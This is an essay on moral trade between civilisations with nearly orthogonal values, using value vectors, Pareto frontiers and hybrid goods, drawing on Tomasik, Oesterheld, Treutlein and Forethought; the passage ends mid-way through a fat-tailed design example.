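# Gains from trade between civilisations with orthogonal values

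## Whether the values of different civilisations would be nearly orthogonal

Civilisations that want unrelated things might all gain from a bargain in which each slightly changes what it makes, at little cost to itself, and so gives the others much of what they value. Some writers argue that even civilisations too far apart ever to meet could cooperate in this way. The case for such bargains assumes that the civilisations' values are nearly orthogonal, meaning that satisfying one civilisation's values does not in itself satisfy or frustrate the other's. Orthogonality is easy to confuse with other relations between values, which have quite different consequences for trade.

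### Shared, opposed, orthogonal and competing values

Two civilisations share a value when both want the same outcome. If both want sentient creatures to live without pain, each gains from the other's work without a bargain. Their values are opposed when one wants what the other wants to prevent. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, describes deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce suffering there even if most habitats disappear.

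Orthogonal values lie between identical values and opposed ones. Suppose one civilisation cares only about how many staples exist, and another only about the colours of manufactured things. The first loses nothing by making its staples red. Colour is a "free feature" of its staples, meaning a design feature that the maker is indifferent to.

Civilisations with orthogonal values can still compete for the same matter and energy. Someone who values only staples doesn't mind that paperclips exist, but the steel in them could have been used for staples. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, each ruling a separate universe with a hundred tons of steel. Any steel that one uses to benefit the other is an equal loss to the giver, so they have nothing to trade, provided that paperclips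 can't be made into staples. Tomasik reaches the same result for rivals in a single universe. A paperclip faction with twice the power of a staple faction is indifferent between a guaranteed two thirds of the resources and a two-thirds chance of all of them, as long as it cares only about the expected number of paperclips. Oesterheld thinks such pure cases are rare, because most resources suit one goal better than another and many goals are compatible. For example, the same citizens can be both happy and virtuous.

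Few pairs of value systems fit one of these descriptions completely. Tomasik describes two factions that oppose each other on one issue and agree on another, and two civilisations would presumably show the same mixture across many more issues.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a separate idea, holds that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. It relates a goal to an ability within one mind, whereas the orthogonality that matters for trade relates the goals of two minds to each other. Even if Bostrom's thesis were true, every civilisation could happen to want the same thing. If it were false because intelligence ruled out some goals, civilisations could still want unrelated things, as long as a wide variety of goals remained possible. If true, the thesis removes one reason to expect agreement, the idea that sufficiently intelligent minds must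 end up with the same aims.

Oesterheld cites the orthogonality thesis to support a related claim about decision theory, the study of how to choose acts that serve one's goals. He imagines twenty sadists who care only about torturing people. Each can either take some hours of torturing people for himself or give hours to all the others, and because they reason alike, they will probably choose alike. It is therefore rational for each to give, which increases the total amount of torture. Reasoning well about how to get what they want does not make the sadists any less sadistic. Oesterheld adds that values and ways of reasoning may be independent in principle but still be correlated in practice, so we cannot infer from the thesis which values civilisations actually have.

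### Values as vectors

Tomasik quantifies these relations by treating a value system as a vector, a list of weights on features of the world. He uses four features: happiness, knowledge, complexity and the number of paperclips. Hedonistic utilitarians, who care only about happiness, have the vector (1, 0, 0, 0). Another person, who cares mostly about happiness and somewhat about knowledge and complexity, has (0.94, 0.19, 0.28, 0). Both vectors have a length of about 1. To evaluate a change in the world, one multiplies each weight by the change in the corresponding feature and adds the results. This is called the dot product, or inner product. If a change raises happiness by 2, lowers knowledge by 1, raises complexity by 1 and adds 4 paperclips, the utilitarians score it at 2 and the other person scores it at 0.94 × 2 + 0.19 × (−1) + 0.28 × 1 + 0 × 4 = 1.97.

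The inner product can also compare the value systems with each other. For vectors of length 1, it is 1 when the values coincide, 0 when they are orthogonal and −1 when they are exactly opposed. Tomasik's two people have an inner product of 0.94, an angle of about 20 degrees. A paperclip maximiser, with the vector (0, 0, 0, 1), has an inner product of 0 with both of them. The vectors record only what each party wants and contain no information about the steel, so they cannot be used to distinguish orthogonal values that are in competition from those that are not.

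Four dimensions are too few for a civilisation. If n features of the world matter to someone, and each civilisation's values are a unit vector pointing in a random direction in the n-dimensional space of those features, then the inner product of two civilisations' vectors will typically be about 1/√n in size. To see why, we can rotate the axes so that the first civilisation's vector lies along the first axis. The inner product is then the first coordinate of the second civilisation's vector. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square has an expected value of 1/n. The typical size of the inner product is therefore 0.5 for four dimensions, 0.1 for a hundred, and 0.01 for ten thousand, which is a little over half a degree from a right angle. Slight opposition is as likely as slight agreement. With ten thousand dimensions, a civilisation that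 moved the world one unit in its own favourite direction would typically make it better or worse by about a hundredth of a unit according to another civilisation's values.

This result is about random directions, and it is fragile. One reason is that it depends on the units used to measure the features. If two civilisations agree about happiness and disagree about complexity, with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), the inner product of their weights is zero. If complexity is instead measured in units a tenth of the size, each unit matters a tenth as much, so the weights become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Rescaled to length 1, they have an inner product of 0.98, although neither civilisation's values have changed. The angle is meaningful only if the features share a common scale. A natural candidate is how far a given quantity of resources can shift each feature, but nobody knows this for civilisations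 in general.

Unequal weights also make near-orthogonality less likely. Suppose the same ten of the ten thousand features carry 90% of the squared weight in every civilisation's vector. Even if the directions are otherwise random, the typical inner product rises from 0.01 to nearly 0.3, about the same as for random vectors in a dozen dimensions.

A component common to all civilisations' values distorts the estimate most. Suppose every vector contains the same component of length 0.3 and is otherwise random. The inner product of any two is then about 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, nine times what chance alone would produce in ten thousand dimensions. Adding dimensions shrinks the accidental part of the overlap but not the shared part. The important question is therefore how large the shared component is likely to be, which geometry cannot determine.

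### What evolution might make common

Oesterheld claims only "at least weak evidence" about what agents elsewhere value. He reasons that almost all of them either evolved or descend from creatures that did, so studying biological and cultural evolution should reveal something about what they care about. He is reasonably confident that many extraterrestrials care about satisfying the preferences of some other agents, such as harmless ones that can return a favour, and sure that they care less than humans do about the Bible or the United States. He refers readers to other authors for how selection works, so this part of his paper is closer to a research programme than to a finding.

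Some of Oesterheld's evidence concerns how people think about remote societies, because the values that matter for trade with a distant civilisation are the ones people apply to societies far from their own. He cites a 2013 study in which Bain and colleagues asked people to imagine society in 2050 after changes such as the legalisation of marijuana or successful action on climate change. The only expectation that reliably led people to support a policy in the present was that it would make the people of 2050 more caring and moral. Expectations about competence, crime or technological development mattered in only a few contexts or in none. If other evolved species were like this, benevolence would be a good candidate for a value that civilisations share. But the participants were all human, and the study did not ask them to judge overall welfare, so they may have used kindness as a proxy for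 it. Oesterheld treats the result as illustrative.

He also draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose theory divides morality into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Oesterheld expects care and fairness to carry over between societies better than the rest, although people differ widely about what is fair. Loyalty, authority and sanctity attach to particular objects. A species on another planet may value loyalty as much as humans do, but it will be loyal to something else. If values are represented as vectors, two such species put heavy weight on the same type of dimension but have no dimension in common.

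How these considerations combine depends on the shape of what Oesterheld calls value space. He sketches two possibilities, on maps whose placements he says have no factual basis. In one, the values that agents hold form small clusters with empty regions between them, so a slightly wrong estimate of another civilisation's values would describe something nobody wants. In the other, they fill a fairly compact region. He leans towards a version of the second. He observes that on Earth far more people hold many of the moral views of the Quran, or many of those of the Bible, than defend a mixture of the two. But these combinations are partly accidents of history, and in a large enough universe other combinations would fill the gaps. This argument shows that the gaps between clusters may be fuller than one planet suggests, but it does not establish how wide the whole region is. Oesterheld also expects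 many long-lived civilisations to create artificial superintelligences whose values may differ from those of their makers, which weakens any forecast based on evolution alone.

Civilisations can share instrumental goals, which are only means to other ends, without sharing values. Oesterheld notes that people with very different moral aims all seek money and political influence, because these help with almost anything. Two civilisations that both want steel, one for paperclips and one for staples, share an instrumental goal but are in the same position as the queen and the king.

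### Whether reflection brings values together

Even if evolution gives civilisations different values, they might come to agree through reasoning. Some moral realists, who hold that moral facts are as real as scientific ones, believe that any rational agent who investigates morality will eventually discover them. Oesterheld doubts this, partly because decision theories cover how to pursue goals but not which goals to have. He also notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Tomasik hold similar views on decision theory but have very different values. Two writers from overlapping circles are weak evidence about civilisations across the universe, but their disagreement does count against quick convergence.

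A more developed argument comes from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill on whether people in the future will come to agree about what is good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people with very different outlooks agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy largely because these are useful for many different ends, so the agreement does not show that their underlying values are nearly the same. Someone who believes that only pleasure matters and someone who believes that only satisfied preferences matter will both want people to be healthy. Once technology has made people healthy, the two would begin to favour different kinds of life. The first might prefer a life of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second would consider a poor life.

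Outward agreement also has social causes. Forethought's essay uses the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it under heavy pressure from the US federal government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Civilisations that never meet could not pressure each other to conform in this way. Forethought also considers the long drift of industrial societies towards secular and individualist values a poor guide to whether such civilisations would converge, because the drift may reflect one contingent wave of influence, the needs of an industrial economy, or the incentives that trade creates to conform.

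People's values may also be similar now because nobody has done much moral reflection yet. Forethought pictures reflection as at least partly a random walk. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but if they walk a hundred miles, slight differences in heading leave them far apart. For a rough calculation using the geometry above, suppose two views start as the same vector of length 1, and reflection adds to each an independent random step of length d in a space of very many dimensions. The steps are nearly orthogonal to each other and to the starting vector, so the resulting views, rescaled to length 1, have an inner product of about 1/(1 + d²). That is 0.5 when the step is as long as the original vector, 0.1 when it is three times as long and 0.01 when it is ten times as long.

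The calculation assumes that the steps are independent. If the arguments that move one thinker tend to move others in the same direction, the steps share a component, and if that component is large enough, the views converge. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider what could cause this. If moral facts exist, beings with very different starting points, including aliens, might come to hold the same moral beliefs. Forethought grants that convergence is likelier on this assumption but questions whether the beliefs would motivate anyone. Some theories allow a person to sincerely believe that stealing is wrong and be no less inclined to steal. On rival theories, moral belief does motivate, which gives people who are content with their present aims a reason not to find out what is right. Trade depends on the values a civilisation acts on, so convergence in belief alone would change little.

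Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that shared human nature would make people's values converge if there are no moral facts, because too much would be left open. Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians and want the greatest possible balance of happiness over suffering. They must still decide what happiness is, which kinds of brain or other physical structure produce it most efficiently, and which of the many possible experiences are best. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such questions free parameters and see no reason why separate processes of reflection should settle them in the same way. Reflection itself has free parameters, such as how much weight to give first intuitions against simplicity. For humans to converge, something about the world itself would have to draw different minds to the same values, and it might affect non-human minds too.

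However, they set a demanding standard for agreement, which is that a near-best future on one view must also be near-best on the other. Two sets of values can fail that test and still have an inner product of 0.5, so an argument against full convergence does not establish orthogonality.

Small differences in values can matter more than an inner product indicates. Oesterheld discusses Yudkowsky's example of a mind with almost every human value except the dislike of boredom. Its vector would be nearly parallel to a human one, but it might fill the future with a single excellent experience repeated endlessly, which Yudkowsky regards as almost worthless. If he is right, human values are not a weighted sum of separate features, and Tomasik acknowledges that his vectors can represent only weighted sums. Oesterheld thinks Yudkowsky overstates the point, since a world of repetitive happiness would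 still be much better than a world of suffering, though he allows that his own priorities may influence this judgement.

None of this supports an inner product as low as 0.01 for civilisations that evolved. Natural selection probably gives them some concerns in common, but because of the free parameters they would still differ independently on a great deal. A value well above 0.01 and well below 1 seems a reasonable guess, though there is currently no way to measure it. The argument for trade still holds, because the gains from a bargain change gradually with the angle between the parties' values.

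### Why similar values can leave less to trade

Two parties with similar values may gain less from trading with each other than with someone whose values are quite different. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Annie and Bob, who both believe in the importance of spiritual worship but worship different deities, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Although Annie and Bob have more in common, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect either of them to gain more from a bargain with Claudia than from one with the other. Annie and Bob agree that no single act can be the worship of both deities, so whatever goes to one form of worship is lost to the other. The essay borrows the phrase "narcissism of small differences" for this effect.

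The vectors don't show why Claudia is a better trading partner for Annie than Bob is. If worship of Annie's deity, worship of Bob's deity and the state of the environment each get a dimension, then Annie, Bob and Claudia have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and every pair has an inner product of zero. Claudia is the better partner because of what people can make. A congregation can worship in a forest that it also protects, and this arrangement is a hybrid good, one thing that scores highly on two value systems at once. The example depends on the stipulation that worship is exclusive. If Annie's deity had no objection to sharing a temple, Bob would be as good a partner as Claudia.

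The stipulation may hold quite often among evolved species. If selection tends to produce loyalty, reverence for authority and a sense of the sacred, and history attaches these to different objects on every planet, then two civilisations could be very similar in character but have little to offer each other on those points. A species devoted to something no human has ever cared about might be a better partner, if humans could provide it without giving up much of what they want.

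## Why a small concession can cost little and give much

A civilisation makes a design concession when it changes something it produces because another civilisation values the change. The maker loses nothing if the change doesn't affect anything it values, but few changes meet that condition. Even colouring staples uses material for pigment that could have gone into more staples. A maker can still lose very little by changing a feature it cares about, provided that it starts from its own best design and changes it only slightly.

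### Small steps away from the best design

Suppose a civilisation builds habitats for its people and gives each habitat the area of open water that suits them best. A graph of the habitat's value to them against the area of water is flat at its peak, so slightly more or less water would be almost as good. A distant civilisation values open water for its own sake and would like far more of it. Its own graph is still rising at that area, so it would gain more from a small increase than the builders would lose.

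Let e be the size of the change. The builders lose about ke²/2, where k measures how sharply their graph curves at the top. The other civilisation gains about se, where s is the slope of its graph at the same point. If k and s are both 1, a change of 0.1 means the builders lose 0.005 and the other civilisation gains 0.1, twenty times as much. With a change of 0.01, they lose 0.00005 and the other gains 0.01, two hundred times as much. The ratio improves as the change shrinks, although a tiny change gives only a tiny benefit. The trade can be judged without comparing one civilisation's satisfaction with the other's, because if each makes the 0.1 change for the other, each loses 0.005 and gains 0.1, both measured by its own values.

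In *Marginal charity* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to everyday choices. He observed that people and organisations often set prices, qualities and locations to maximise some private gain, while the gain to the rest of the world usually peaks at a different choice. Someone who moves a little from the choice that is best for them towards the one that is best for everyone else gives up very little and may do others a lot of good. *Tiny steps towards an incrementally better world* (2013), from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, uses the example of a meal. Each mouthful matters to someone who is desperately hungry or painfully full, but at just the right amount the benefit of eating more exactly balances the drawback.

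Hanson attributes the distance between the two peaks to market failures. Where markets work well, a buyer who wants red staples pays for them, so the manufacturer has already taken the buyer's wishes into account. Civilisations that have never traded have made no such adjustments, so there is more reason to expect concessions that sacrifice little between them than between neighbours in one economy. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), a game-theoretic study of civilisations that cannot interact, uses Hanson's idea to argue that players who have so far pursued only their own goals can begin to help others with no marginal loss to their own goals.

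A drawback of small concessions is that outsiders may not recognise them as generous. *Marginal charity*, an EA Forum entry on Hanson's idea, gives the example of a property developer who estimates that a twelve-storey building would make the most profit, but builds thirteen storeys out of moderate altruism. To an outsider, the thirteenth storey looks no more generous than the twelfth. A civilisation could likewise make thousands of small concessions and still be unable to prove its goodwill with them, even to a neighbour who could see everything it built.

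When a product has many features, its maker can spread a concession over them and lose even less. Suppose the habitats have ten features that do not interact, each with k and s equal to 1. Changing every feature by 0.01 gives the other civilisation 0.1, and the builders lose 0.0005. If they gave the same amount by changing only one feature, they would lose ten times as much.

### When the first step already costs something

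The argument fails if the maker's graph is not flat where the maker stops. A civilisation that has turned all its steel into staples stopped only because the steel ran out. Its best option is at a corner, the edge of what it can do, and it loses a gram of staples for every gram of steel it gives away, starting with the first. A graph can also come to a sharp point in the middle of its range. For example, the first second by which a clock is wrong may do as much harm as the tenth. Some features also change only in large steps. The developer cannot add a tenth of a storey, so if demand for a thirteenth storey is poor, even the smallest concession may be expensive.

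One party may lose almost nothing by making a small concession, while the other loses in proportion to what it gives. Tomasik draws an illustrative curve for his deep ecologists and animal welfarists, on which each side's value runs from 0 to 100. If the welfarists get w, the ecologists get 100 − w²/100. Ecologists in full control start at w = 0 and can give the welfarists 10 points while losing 1. Welfarists in full control start at w = 100 and lose 10 points if they give the ecologists 19. Even for very small gifts, they lose about one point for every two they give.

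The two sides would still gain from an exchange. Under Treutlein's general condition, which applies when the range of possible outcomes has a smooth edge, gains are available whenever the parties differ in their marginal rates of substitution, the rates at which each can turn its own value into the other's. A flat top guarantees a difference because one party's rate of loss starts at zero, but the rates can also differ when both parties lose something from the first step. Ord's *Moral trade* (2015) describes such a case. Paul cares about poverty, and Victoria cares much more about animals. He gives up meat, and in return she gives several hundred dollars a year to fight poverty. Neither would make this sacrifice alone. Paul loses something from the first meal, but he thinks the result is well worth it.

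Corners reduce the opportunities for trade. Treutlein notes that at a corner, the same choice can be best under several slightly different weightings of the parties' goals. Two civilisations at corners could therefore have somewhat different priorities and still have nothing to exchange.

A flat top shows that some gain exists, but the gain can also be very small if the top is narrow. Suppose two civilisations in mirror-image positions each make a change of size e for the other. Each gains se − ke²/2, which is largest when e = s/k and then equals s²/(2k). With s and k both equal to 1, the largest gain is 0.5. If k is 100, so that the makers' value falls away a hundred times as sharply, it is only 0.005. Treutlein gives a similar example, in which the range of possible outcomes bends so sharply at the starting point that almost no gains remain.

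### Two civilisations with one region each

Calculating the whole gain requires considering large changes as well as small ones. Suppose two civilisations control one region each, and each region can be worth at most 1 to either civilisation. Every possible design for a region has a value to its maker and a value to the other civilisation. Plotting these values against each other produces a set of points. The outer edge of this set is the Pareto frontier, the outcomes at which neither civilisation can gain without the other losing.

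In a simple case, the frontier is a quarter circle of radius 1. If a civilisation turns its design by an angle θ away from the one it likes best, the design is worth cos θ to that civilisation and sin θ to the other. The frontier has this shape if a region's owner can move the world by one unit in any direction in the space of features, and the two civilisations' value vectors are at right angles. Treutlein gets the same shape by assuming that value grows with the square root of the resources spent on it. On that assumption, a turn of 0.1 radian means spending about 1% of a region's resources on the other civilisation, which gives it about 10% of the most it could get from the region.

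If the civilisations make no deal, each gets 1 from its own region and nothing from the other. This outcome is called the disagreement point. If each turns its design by 0.1 radian, or just under six degrees, it keeps 99.5% of the value of its own region and receives about 10% of the maximum from the other, for a total of 1.095.

| Turn made by each civilisation | Value from own region | Value from the other region | Total for each |
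|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5.7° (0.1 radian) | 0.995 | 0.100 | 1.095 |
| 13.6° | 0.972 | 0.235 | 1.207 |
| 22.9° (0.4 radian) | 0.921 | 0.389 | 1.310 |
| 45° | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1.414 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The total is highest at 45 degrees, where each region gives both civilisations 71% of what it could give either one. Half of the possible gain comes in the first 13.6 degrees of the turn, where each party gives up less than 3% of what its own region could provide. Near 45 degrees, each party loses almost as much by turning further as it gains from the other doing the same. Beyond 45 degrees it loses more than it gains, and at 90 degrees each works entirely for the other and receives the same total as at the start.

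Both sides can gain even when one is larger. Treutlein works through a case in which three quarters of the civilisations hold one set of values and a quarter hold another, again with circular frontiers. Without a bargain, the two sets of values reach 0.75 and 0.25. Under one standard rule for dividing the gains, they rise to about 0.92 and 0.39, so the minority gains more in proportion. Every region, whoever owns it, ends up with the same design, about 23 degrees from the majority's favourite. If two regions had different designs, one owner could move a little towards the majority's values and the other a little towards the minority's, and both sets of values would gain. Treutlein proves more generally that, when frontiers are smooth, the parties exhaust the possible gains only if everyone maximises the same weighted sum of their values.

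### Why orthogonal values are not enough

The paperclip queen and the staple king also have orthogonal values, but their frontier is a straight line. If each spends a fraction x of their steel on the other's product, each gets 1 − x from their own universe and x from the other's. The total is always 1, the same as without trade. Splitting the steel equally gives each of them 50% of the value of each universe, whereas the halfway design on a quarter-circle frontier gives each of them 71%.

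Orthogonal values are therefore not enough for gains from trade. The frontier must also bulge outwards beyond the straight line joining the two parties' favourite designs, and whether it does depends on what a civilisation can build.

Tomasik expects that, in general, frontiers bulge whenever two sets of values are not complete opposites. In his example, the deep ecologists and the animal welfarists each have an even chance of winning full control, so each expects 50 points out of 100. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals but keep some of every species, starting with the animals that matter least to the ecologists, such as insects that no larger animal depends on. He suggests that each side might then get about 60 points with certainty. The example is plausible because the ecologists care about some animals much more than others. But his general claim is too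 strong, because the frontier in his own example of paperclips and staples is straight even though those values are not opposites.

A straight frontier is the worst case for parties with linear values, meaning values on which doubling the resources always doubles the value. Such a civilisation can always use its own favourite design in one part of its region and the other party's in the rest, which gives a point on the straight line. With other values the frontier can bend inwards. Tomasik imagines an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, so that half of a region's matter yields only a quarter of the value. If two such agents wanted different kinds of brain and each divided its region equally between them, each would get a quarter from each region, which is half of what it would get by keeping its own region for itself. Tomasik thinks that agents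 like this are rare.

### The twofold ceiling and larger groups

Two equal parties with linear values can at most double what they have by trading, however far the frontier of possible outcomes bulges outward. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) illustrates this with two people who each control a galaxy. One wants pleasure and the other wants freedom. The first could allow more freedom in a blissful society with little loss of pleasure, and the second could look for ways to make a free society more pleasant. Even if each achieves 99.999% of the possible value in both galaxies, neither more than doubles what they had, because each already had the full value of one galaxy and the second cannot be worth more than the first.

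The trade in red staples reaches this ceiling if the civilisation that cares about colour doesn't mind what it paints and the pigment takes no resources to make. Both civilisations then fill their regions with red staples, and each gets full value from both regions. Ord's Victoria comes close to the ceiling. She roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering because Paul now eats no meat either.

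The maximum gain is twofold only because the parties have equal resources. A party that controls a share s of all the resources can multiply its value by at most 1/s, since it already gets full value from that share. A party with 1% of the resources could in principle increase its value a hundredfold, but its partner with the other 99% could gain no more than about 1%.

With N equal parties whose values are all orthogonal, the ceiling rises to N. How close the parties come to it again depends on the shape of the frontier. If the frontier is straight, an equal division gives each party 1/N of its maximum from each region, so its total from all N regions is back to 1. If the frontier is part of a sphere, the squares of the parties' values from one region add up to 1, so an equal division gives each party 1/√N from each region and √N in total.

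| Frontier | Value of one region to each party | Multiplier | Multiplier for N = 2 | Multiplier for N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1/N | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sphere | 1/√N | √N | 1.41 | 10 |
| One design perfect for all | 1 | N | 2 | 100 |

When values are linear, a hundredfold gain for a hundred parties would require a single hybrid good that is nearly optimal for all hundred value systems. Forethought does not expect such a good to exist in most cases. On a spherical frontier, a hundredfold gain is possible without a perfect design, but it takes ten thousand parties, each of whom gets only 1% of the possible value from any one region.

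### How the angle between values changes the gain

So far the values have been exactly orthogonal, but the gain can be calculated for any angle in the model in which a region's owner can move the world one unit in any direction. Let c be the inner product of the two civilisations' value vectors, which for vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. Without a bargain, each civilisation gets 1 from its own region and c from the other's, for a total of 1 + c. In the best equal bargain, each turns its design halfway towards the other's favourite, so both regions have the same design. Each region then gives each civilisation √((1 + c)/2), for a total of √(2(1 + c)). Each civilisation therefore gains √(2(1 + c)) − (1 + c).

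| Cosine | Angle | Total without a bargain | Total with a bargain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 20° | 1.94 | 1.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 1.50 | 1.73 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 90° | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| −0.5 | 120° | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| −0.9 | 154° | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| −1 | 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row describes two people whose value vectors Tomasik compares, a hedonistic utilitarian and someone with slightly broader values. They have little to gain from trade, because each already gets most of what they want from the other's region. Exact opposites have nothing to gain, since every change that helps one harms the other equally.

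The largest gain comes at a cosine of −0.5, where the parties are mildly opposed. Before the bargain, each civilisation's favourite design does half a unit of harm by the other's values. After it, each region gives each party half a unit of benefit. Each party loses half a unit at home and gains a whole unit abroad, half of which comes from ending the harm.

A first small step still gives the most when the two civilisations' values are orthogonal. If the angle between the values is φ, a small turn of size e gives the other civilisation about e × sin φ, which is 13% lower at 60 or 120 degrees than at 90. In this model, widening the angle increases the good done by a small step only up to 90 degrees, whereas 80,000 Hours proposes that a step of a given size does more good the further apart the private and social optimums are. Mildly opposed parties gain more overall than orthogonal ones because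 they have further to turn before their designs meet. At 120 degrees each turns by 60 degrees, compared with 45 at a right angle.

Civilisations that share some values lose only part of the gain. If evolution and reflection left them with a cosine of 0.3 between their values, the gain would be 0.31, three quarters of the gain at a right angle. Estimating the overlap exactly is therefore not very important unless the overlap is large.

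At a cosine of −0.9, a bargain multiplies each party's total by about four and a half, from 0.10 to 0.45, although the absolute gain is smaller than at a right angle. The multiplier exceeds the twofold ceiling because Forethought's calculation assumes that the other party's region is worth nothing without a bargain, whereas here it does harm. As the values approach exact opposition, the multiplier grows without limit while the absolute gain shrinks to nothing, so the multiplier is a poor measure of how much such parties should care about reaching a deal.

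All these gains depend on the curved frontier. If each region can only be divided between the two favourite designs, each party's total stays at 1 + c however they divide it, so neither can gain at any angle.

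## Designs that serve two sets of values at once

A hybrid good pushes the frontier outwards because it serves two sets of values better than dividing the resources would. When both civilisations have linear values, a simple test shows whether a design does this. Suppose that filling a region with the design would give one civilisation a share a of the most it could get from the region, and give the other a share b. If they instead divided the region between their favourite designs, their shares would add up to 1, so the new design is worth building only if a + b exceeds 1. Red staples pass this test if pigment takes no resources, because a and b are then both 1. Other proposed designs are harder to judge.

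### Paperclips inside staples

Tomasik imagines a staple with enough room inside it for paperclips. Staple makers would not normally put any there, but they could offer to do so in return for more than their usual share of the resources. He assumes nobody can design a paperclip with room for staples, so only one side can make this offer.

Whether such a staple is a hybrid good depends on what is scarce. The staple king in Oesterheld's example has a hundred tons of steel. A paperclip takes as much steel inside a staple as anywhere else, so if steel is the only limit, nesting saves no steel and the frontier is still straight. Nesting would help a king who had plenty of steel but was running out of room, or one whose machines left scraps of wire usable for paperclips but not staples.

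If a staple takes one gram of steel, the king can make 100 million plain staples from a hundred metric tons. If an added feature uses 1% of the steel, he makes 99 million. At 10% he makes 90 million, and at 50% he makes 50 million. Whether he should accept the loss depends on how much the feature is worth to the other civilisation, which we can suppose makes a matching change for him. The table gives each side's total from both regions. Without a bargain, each total would be 1.

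| Share of resources the feature uses | Staples from 100 tons | Total if the feature gives the other side 5% of its maximum | Total if it gives 50% | Total if it gives 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 million | 1.04 | 1.49 | 1.99 |
| 10% | 90 million | 0.95 | 1.40 | 1.90 |
| 50% | 50 million | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The maker could always use the same resources for the other side's favourite design, so a feature is worth adding only if it gives the other side a larger share of its maximum than the share of resources it uses. A feature that uses half the steel is worth adding if it gives the other side everything it could want from the region, but one that uses a tenth is not worth adding if it gives only a twentieth. Paperclips that need their own steel give a share equal to the share of steel they use, so the king gains nothing by hiding them in staples.

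### Robot animals and wise minds

The compromise between Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists passes the test, since each side gets about 60 points out of 100, making a + b equal to 1.2. The 60 is only a guess, but it is close to the 61.8 or so that each faction would get from an equal division on the curve he draws for them.

Much of that gain comes from keeping some animals and removing others, so the planet serves both factions although no single animal does. Tomasik also suggests hybrids that could serve both at once. Certain ecologists might accept lifelike robot animals whose capacity to suffer switches off at moments such as being eaten. Others might accept simulations of the Earth's original wildlife that leave out the computations that constitute suffering. A robot zebra, for example, could satisfy both people who want to see zebras on the plain and people who want no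 zebra to be in pain.

Tomasik acknowledges two problems with the robots. They would probably have to suffer somewhat to get about in the world, and some people would not want them. He cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who is glad to know there are predators in his woods even if he never sees them, and would be less satisfied with robot ones. Dennett values the animals' wildness, which no robot can supply however well it is made. The robots therefore serve as a hybrid good only for ecologists who care about how wildlife looks and behaves.

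Another of Tomasik's examples concerns a robotics company whose training algorithm works extremely well but makes the robots suffer. After a long fight, the legislature allows the algorithm only where the company can show an ethics committee a clear need for it, which is another case of sorting. Elsewhere in the essay, he considers people who want to prevent suffering and pay others to use a painless algorithm that costs slightly more. That algorithm is a hybrid good, so the table above applies to it. If it does the same work for 1% more resources, its user loses about 1% of output, and those who object to the suffering get everything they wanted.

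In the most ambitious proposal, from Forethought, a group that cares only about bliss and a group that cares mainly about wisdom might agree to create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Forethought calls two views "resource-compatible" when the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, even if the best use of those resources on one view would be nearly worthless on the other.

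A companion essay, *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), gives a reason to doubt that bliss and wisdom are compatible in this way. Agreement about health and wealth would not help a civilisation that was designing new kinds of beings. It might create "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. Someone who values knowledge and friendship would think such a future had lost almost everything. Someone who cares only about experience might see a future full of achievement and understanding as a tremendous waste of resources that could have run happiness machines. Whether the blissful and wise society could compete with these two specialised designs depends on how much each side would lose by accepting it.

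### Whether rigid values leave room for compromise

Forethought considers mutual gains especially unlikely between people whose values are linear and who care about the distant future as much as the present. Hybrid goods make such gains possible in principle, but if each side's values are best served by a very specific use of resources, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that any compromise would give either side much more than keeping its resources for itself.

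*No Easy Eutopia* gives reasons for thinking that the best uses of resources are so particular. On a linear view, each portion of resources contributes to the total independently of the others. Some arrangement of matter therefore yields the most value per unit of resources, and the ideal future contains as many copies of it as possible. The arrangement might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a computer the size of a sugar cube running a brief and simple experience of bliss. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect value per unit of resources to have a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few arrangements are far better than nearly all the rest. Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers have fat-tailed distributions, and they suggest that experiences do too. In one survey they cite, more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense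 as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about arrangements of matter that nobody has built, but they add that anyone who is unsure whether the tail is fat should expect a fat-tailed distribution on average.

Hybrid goods are much rarer when the distribution of value across designs has a fat tail, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose engineers can choose among a trillion designs, and how well a design serves one civilisation has nothing to do with how well it serves the other. An average design is worth nothing to either. The engineers want a design that gives each civilisation at least 60% of the value of its favourite, which would clearly be better than dividing the region in half.

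If the scores follow a bell curve, many designs score close to the best one. About 12 million of the trillion reach 60% of the best score for one civilisation, and about 12 million reach 60% for the other. About 150 designs do both by chance. The best of these gives each civilisation about 68% of its best score, close to the 71% that each gets halfway along a quarter-circle frontier.

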